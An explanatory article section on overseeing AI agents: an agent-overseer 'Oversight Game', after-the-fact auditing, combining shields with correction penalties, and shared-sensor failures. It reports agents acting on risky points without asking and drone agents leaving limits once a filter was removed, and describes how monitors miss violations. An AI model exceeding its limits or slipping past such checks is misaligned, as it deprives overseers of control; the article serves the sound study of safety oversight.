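In a grid with lava, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and checking. Consulting the overseer was therefore worthwhile if it lowered the risk of a violation by more than 0.2/50, or 0.4 percentage points. The overseer knew nothing about the goal and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The agent and overseer still learned to reach the goal without violations, and both intervened about 28% of the time.

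Overman and Bayati then had two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model play the agent and the overseer in 144 office and household tasks. In one, a user asks for guests to have access to a smart lock but doesn't say which guests or for how long. The trained agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer checked at 99.8% and 2.7%.

These rates show that two models can learn to coordinate, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had marked the risky points when they built the tasks, so the reward always reflected the risk correctly, and consulting the overseer always made the next step safe. Human overseers make mistakes, and someone who receives dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. The agent also passed about one risky point in 170 without asking, where the overseer could do nothing.

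Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting alone instead of asking, the overseer is no worse off. This follows immediately when the agent and overseer have the same reward. The practical difficulty is writing a reward that matches what the overseer cares about.

### Auditing afterwards

An audit comes too late to prevent harm. If the robot makes 100 trips a day and enters the bedroom on 2% of them, an owner who checks once a week discovers the problem after about 14 visits. But she has more time and more evidence than a monitor that must reach a verdict at every step. She can find the broken mug in the bin, compare one run with another, or search old logs for something she hadn't thought to check before.

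Like Zhou and Tao's hidden tests, the audit has no effect on the reward, so the owner can use it to measure the reward monitor's recall. She needs to include runs that the monitor did not flag, because auditing only the flagged runs would reveal false positives but not missed violations. If the audit shows that the monitor catches half of the violations, the average penalty for a violation is half of what she intended.

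### Combining the methods

The best-tested combination is blocking with a penalty for each correction. With a penalty alone, an agent must commit violations to learn from them, and blocking alone can leave it dependent on the blocker. The drone agents with a correction weight of 10 had neither problem. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests lifting a shield gradually as the agent learns the constraints. The drone results are a reason for caution, because even the agents with the largest correction penalty left the limits once the filter was off. Another reason to keep the shield is that it stays outside the policy, whereas a rule built into the policy through rewards requires retraining whenever the rule changes, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) points out. Like a restraining bolt, a shield also lets someone other than the agent's developer set the rule.

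Blocking suits violations that are serious and easy to predict, such as entering the bedroom. A reward suits behaviour that is a matter of degree, such as carrying mugs gently, and can come from a written rule or from people's judgements. Other actions are acceptable on some days and not on others. The Oversight Game lets the agent decide whether to ask about these, but a shield can force it to ask by blocking a listed action, such as opening the front door, until a person approves it. This works only for actions that somebody thought to list.

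Several of these methods can fail together if they share a sensor. If the robot's camera misidentifies the bedroom as the hall, the shield lets the robot in, the monitor deducts nothing and the robot doesn't ask. An audit of the camera's log alone will also miss the visit, but the pressure mat under the bedroom carpet would still record it.
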